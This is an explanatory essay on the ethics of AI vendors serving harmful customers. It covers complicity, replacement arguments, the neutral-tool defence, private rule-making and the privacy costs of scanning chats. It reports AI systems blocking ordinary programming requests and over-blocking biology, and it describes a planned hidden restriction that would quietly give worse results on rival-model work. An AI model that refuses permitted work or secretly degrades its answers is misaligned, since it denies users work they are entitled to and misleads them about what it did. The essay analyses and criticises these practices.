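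A hypothetical police force wants lists of peaceful protesters to arrest. There is a 50% chance that it will use one vendor's model, a 30% chance that it will use a rival's and a 20% chance that it will use an open-weight model, so the first vendor's centrality is 0.5. In this example, the badness is 10, centrality is the whole contribution, and the vendor doesn't share the police's purpose. While the vendor has only faint hints of what is happening, its responsibility might be 0.2, so its blame is 0.2 × 10 × 0.5 = 1. If a newspaper publishes the force's plans and the vendor keeps serving the force, responsibility rises to 1 and blame to 5. Nobody can really measure badness on a ten-point scale, but because responsibility multiplies everything else, a vendor that couldn't have known bears no blame, however terrible the use.

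Lepora and Goodin say you "should have known" something if you could have found it out and ought to have made the effort. Vendors differ greatly in what they could find out and what they could do about it.

| Supplier | How it could learn of a wrongful use | Whether it could stop contributing |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, before the Guardian's report on Unit 8200 | By questioning its own staff or opening the stored files | Yes |
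| Microsoft, after its second inquiry | It already had evidence | Yes, and it disabled some services |
| Anthropic, on the Pentagon's classified network | Only if somebody told it | It could withhold new versions but not switch off the installed one |
| Moonshot, after publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights | Mostly from news or police reports | No |

Microsoft's responsibility was greatest if it kept supplying the unit after the inquiry. A vendor that runs a service can stop at any time, so each day it continues is a new choice. Moonshot made a single choice that it can't reverse, so it had to consider misuse beforehand. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) applies similar reasoning to commercial AI likely to be used in war, arguing that developers must address the outcomes they can reasonably foresee and can reduce their responsibility by taking feasible precautions.

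How closely a vendor works with the customer matters too. The online summary treats a researcher who improves facial recognition as a contributor to later abuses, but it treats consultants as joint wrongdoers if they install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people.

None of this explains why a vendor should call the police, because a vendor that has closed an account no longer contributes to any harm done through it. A moral duty to warn would need some other basis, such as a duty to rescue people when doing so involves little effort or risk.

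The complicity argument is hardest to apply when people disagree about what is wrong. Almost everyone would condemn the arrest lists, but Salesforce also refuses to support rifle sales that gun groups defend as a lawful trade. If the gun groups are right, Salesforce is denying a service to people who have done nothing wrong, and avoids no complicity by doing so. Lepora and Goodin's account implies that a vendor is responsible for its contribution to a wrong, but it doesn't establish whose moral judgement the vendor should use.

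### Replacement

In 2014 the Hong Kong police used British-made tear gas against pro-democracy protesters. Britain's foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, thought its origin hardly mattered: "They could buy CS gas from the US." Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument. On this argument, a sale is permissible if another supplier would have made it anyway, because the victims are no worse off.

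Anthropic has reasoned similarly about its own research. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that the company wouldn't pause development alone, because the "least cautious" developers could catch up. But Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms even though other vendors were ready to accept them. These positions are compatible if Anthropic thinks that pausing alone would make the world more dangerous and that refusing the Pentagon would at worst change nothing.

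Before a seller can argue that its sale makes no difference, it needs to know whether other suppliers could meet the whole demand as soon and as cheaply, and whether they might refuse later. Christensen points out that a customer usually has a reason for choosing one supplier over another, so the seller should presume that its sale does make a difference. He also mentions a licence that let a British firm sell unlimited tear gas to Hong Kong. A government that doesn't know how much it has allowed a firm to sell can hardly know that the sales are harmless, and a vendor that keeps no record of a customer's use is in much the same position.

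The Stimson Center, an American think tank, argues that in arms sales this reasoning exaggerates the risks of refusing. For AI, the evidence varies by customer. Unit 8200 seems to have moved its recordings within days, but a hacker whom every leading vendor refuses has to use an open-weight model some months behind the vendors' own.

A vendor's refusal can also affect other customers, even if a rival serves the one it refused. Todd (2012), in *The Replaceability Issue in the Ethics of Career Choice*, notes that whoever takes the job you turn down leaves another job open, which someone else then fills, and so on. Similarly, computing power is scarce, so a rival that takes on a surveillance agency may have less of it to sell to a drug company.

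In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) defends replacement reasoning for people choosing a career. He imagines Sophie, who could work for a petrochemical company and give much of her salary to charity. If someone else in the job would have caused just as much pollution, her taking it leaves nobody worse off and helps the people who benefit from her donations. He also cites Oskar Schindler, who made munitions for the Nazis, deliberately ran his factories inefficiently, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

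By this reasoning, a careful vendor might do more good by serving a questionable customer under strict limits than by leaving it to a laxer rival. But a vendor that supplies exactly what its rival would have supplied, and keeps the profit, can't claim, as Schindler or Sophie could, that its involvement prevented something worse.

Some philosophers deny that "someone else would do it anyway" is ever an excuse for causing harm. In an example from Victor Tadros, a soldier is about to kill a villager and offers Jim some jellybeans to do it instead. The villager dies either way, but it would surely be wrong for Jim to accept. Christensen notes that the comparison isn't exact, because Jim intends the death, whereas a seller may only foresee harm.

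Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job making them, which a keener chemist will take if he refuses. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to refuse, because the work would violate his deepest commitments. MacAskill replies that this reason applies only to people who have such commitments, and that a commitment can be based on a mistake. It is unclear whether a company can have such commitments, but its employees can. The Microsoft workers who protested could reasonably object to doing the work themselves, even if Amazon was willing to do it.

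Christensen's own reply is that one vendor's sale may take the place of another's, but its offer to sell doesn't. If three vendors offer to supply a brutal police force, its victims learn that three companies care little about them, even though only one gets the contract. He calls this an "expressed harm". It seems real but small compared with being arrested, and he accepts that a sale's benefits could outweigh it.

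A vendor may also argue that its share of the harm is tiny. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019) explains Jonathan Glover's answer, in which 100 bandits raid a village where each of 100 people has a plate of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. Nobody would notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers are left with no lunch, and Glover assigns each bandit a full share of the harm. An agency could likewise split its surveillance among ten vendors so that each handles a piece that looks harmless.

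Glover also describes "spirals", in which one person's choice influences what others do. Anthropic's refusal may have had such an effect, because OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon gained new wording on surveillance after the controversy over the refusal.

### The neutral tool

Many developers have left it to users to judge which uses are acceptable. The developers interviewed for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) wanted to prevent harm but assigned the main responsibility to users. The usual comparison is with a knife, whose maker doesn't know whether the buyer will cut bread or stab someone.

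Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* discusses the harder case of a designer who creates a weapon to defend her country. Her design outlives the war, and she can't prevent others from using it to do harm. The vendor of an open-weight model is in a similar position, but the vendor of a hosted model isn't. When a user asks ChatGPT how to operate a handgun, a system that OpenAI trained writes a new answer on computers that OpenAI or its partners run, and OpenAI can design the system to refuse.

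*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) considers whether toolmakers can reasonably foresee the consequences of how their tools are used and have enough power to prevent them. A vendor that hosts its model has much more power to do this than a knife maker. It can foresee that some users will ask for scam emails, though it often can't tell which of them are scammers. The paper also discusses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's proposal to hold everyone who helps cause a bad outcome fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. That seems too broad, since it could include the company that supplies the data centre's electricity.

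Agents weaken the neutral-tool argument further. Suppose a shopkeeper tells an AI agent to find new customers, and it sends out false discount offers that the shopkeeper never asked for. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues that developers are at least partly responsible in such cases, and cites Google, which accepted "some responsibility" when its self-driving car hit a bus.

Defenders of neutrality can reply that a vendor responsible for everything its model writes will refuse too much. *Personal digital sovereignty* (Rašić, 2026) gives examples from programmers. Claude's coding tool switched one developer to an older model while he was fixing a flaw in his own password manager. Another asked his agent to download and compile a version of the programming language PHP, and the system blocked the request as "violative cyber content". These are anecdotes, but Anthropic has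 also decided that it was blocking too much in biology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August while still barring sensitive work such as virology. Excessive blocking is a reason to judge requests more accurately, but it doesn't show that vendors should stop judging them.

A better argument for neutrality compares vendors to telephone companies, which generally have to serve everyone on fair terms even though some callers are criminals. The comparison works fairly well for cloud storage, where the customer supplies the content, but less well for a chatbot, where the vendor's model writes the replies.

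### Private power

Even if vendors should judge their customers' uses, they may be doing it badly. *The New Governors* (2018), by the legal scholar Kate Klonick, describes how Facebook and YouTube began with loose standards and developed detailed rules, trained moderators and procedures that resembled a legal system, but gave users little say. AI vendors have similar power over work that people do in private, such as drafting a letter or testing their own software.

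People can't contest a restriction they don't know about. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to make the model less useful for developing rival frontier models. The system tells users when it switches them to a weaker model for hacking or biology, but it would not have told them about this restriction. Anthropic's launch document, quoted by Interconnects, mentioned methods such as modifying the user's prompt. The company estimated that the restriction would affect 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026).

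Critics feared that Anthropic's hidden limits would hinder academic research, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A doctoral student, for example, might have received deliberately worse code and concluded that her idea didn't work. After a public outcry, Anthropic soon apologised and made the limits visible, but a less famous rule might not have angered anyone and so might not have been corrected.

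Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, also objects to AI companies drafting public law. He calls a bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress "a bad joke". The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. A school shooting planned with a chatbot would not meet these conditions, so vendors would still make most of the rules about everyday misuse.

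Several proposals would limit this power without stopping vendors from enforcing rules. Under the Santa Clara Principles, which civil society groups and academics released for social media in 2018, companies should publish how much they remove, tell users which rule they broke, and offer an appeal to someone who didn't make the first decision. Klyman noted in 2024 that social media companies regularly reported on enforcement while AI developers disclosed little. The hospital trainer could have sent her letter sooner if the vendor had quoted her thirty emails in a warning and asked what they were for. Vendors can fairly object that a detailed notice helps real fraudsters avoid detection, but they could identify the rule and the conversation without revealing how the classifier works.

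The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further by letting users of online platforms take disputes to certified outside bodies, whose decisions aren't binding. The Act was written for services that host people's posts, so it fits chatbots awkwardly. An outside body would also struggle to hear all of Anthropic's 398,000 appeals in six months. Hearing a random 1% would mean about 30 cases each working day, enough to estimate how often Anthropic wrongly rejects appeals.

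Researchers need protection because testing a vendor's safeguards can look like misuse. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that vendors promise not to sue or ban people for good-faith safety research. Independent organisations such as universities could help decide who qualifies, so that a vendor couldn't exclude its critics. They could also check that applicants aren't criminals posing as researchers, much as vendors already check security testers.

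Vendors can reply that nobody has to use their products. That is a good answer to someone who wants help with a novel and can choose among several chatbots, but a poor one if the leading vendors all adopt the same rule or if a company has built its whole product on one model. Rašić worries that people who rely on such services become passive users who must follow the provider's rules.

### Privacy

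To find the few users who are planning violence, a vendor has to scan everyone's conversations. European courts often judge intrusions like this by asking whether they are proportionate. A measure is proportionate if it has a legitimate aim and helps to achieve it, no milder measure would be as effective, and the benefit justifies the intrusion.

Matching uploads against known child abuse images does well on this test, partly because it reveals almost nothing about innocent people. Searching conversations for planned violence is harder to justify. In the earlier example of a chatbot with a billion users, staff read about 1,100 harmless conversations for every attacker the detector caught.

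Reviewers could read fewer full conversations if they first saw a short summary without the user's name, and opened the conversation only if the summary still looked worrying. If that happened a tenth of the time, they would open about 10,000 conversations instead of 100,000. If the summaries left out the crucial detail in 2% of cases, reviewers would miss about two of the 90 attackers the detector had flagged. Privacy advocates would probably accept that tradeoff, though the victims' families might not.

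Users may censor themselves because they know that a high score from a classifier may bring a human reader. This could happen even if, as some defenders of scanning argue, a classifier doesn't invade anyone's privacy because it is only software and the vendor's computers have to process the prompt anyway. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects had dropped after the 2013 revelations about American surveillance. Those readers feared a government, so a vendor's monitoring may have a smaller effect. But people tell chatbots far more than they reveal by opening an encyclopedia article.

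*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that a developer owes a duty of care to users who confide in an assistant for months and may become dependent on it or lose touch with reality without noticing. On this view, the developer must monitor for these patterns, and if it doesn't, "the not-knowing is itself the violation". This monitoring requires much less intrusion than searching for attackers. A vendor could learn from anonymous group summaries that long conversations reinforce delusions, and retrain the model without identifying anyone.

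### Facts and values

Better evidence would settle some of these disagreements. Researchers could follow what customers do after a vendor cuts them off, and how much delay or extra cost they face. They could also tell one group of volunteers that staff may read their chats and another that nobody can, then compare what each group is willing to ask. Independent audits of bans would show how often vendors misjudge their customers.

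Evidence wouldn't help George decide, because he already knows that someone else will take the job if he doesn't. It also wouldn't settle how many innocent people's conversations staff may read to prevent one killing, or whether a company should refuse a lawful use that its leaders think is wrong.

Microsoft's decision not to open Unit 8200's files involved disagreements about both facts and values. One is whether the files would have revealed the surveillance months earlier. The other is whether Microsoft should have looked, which depends on how much the privacy of its other customers matters compared with that of the Palestinians whose calls the unit had recorded.
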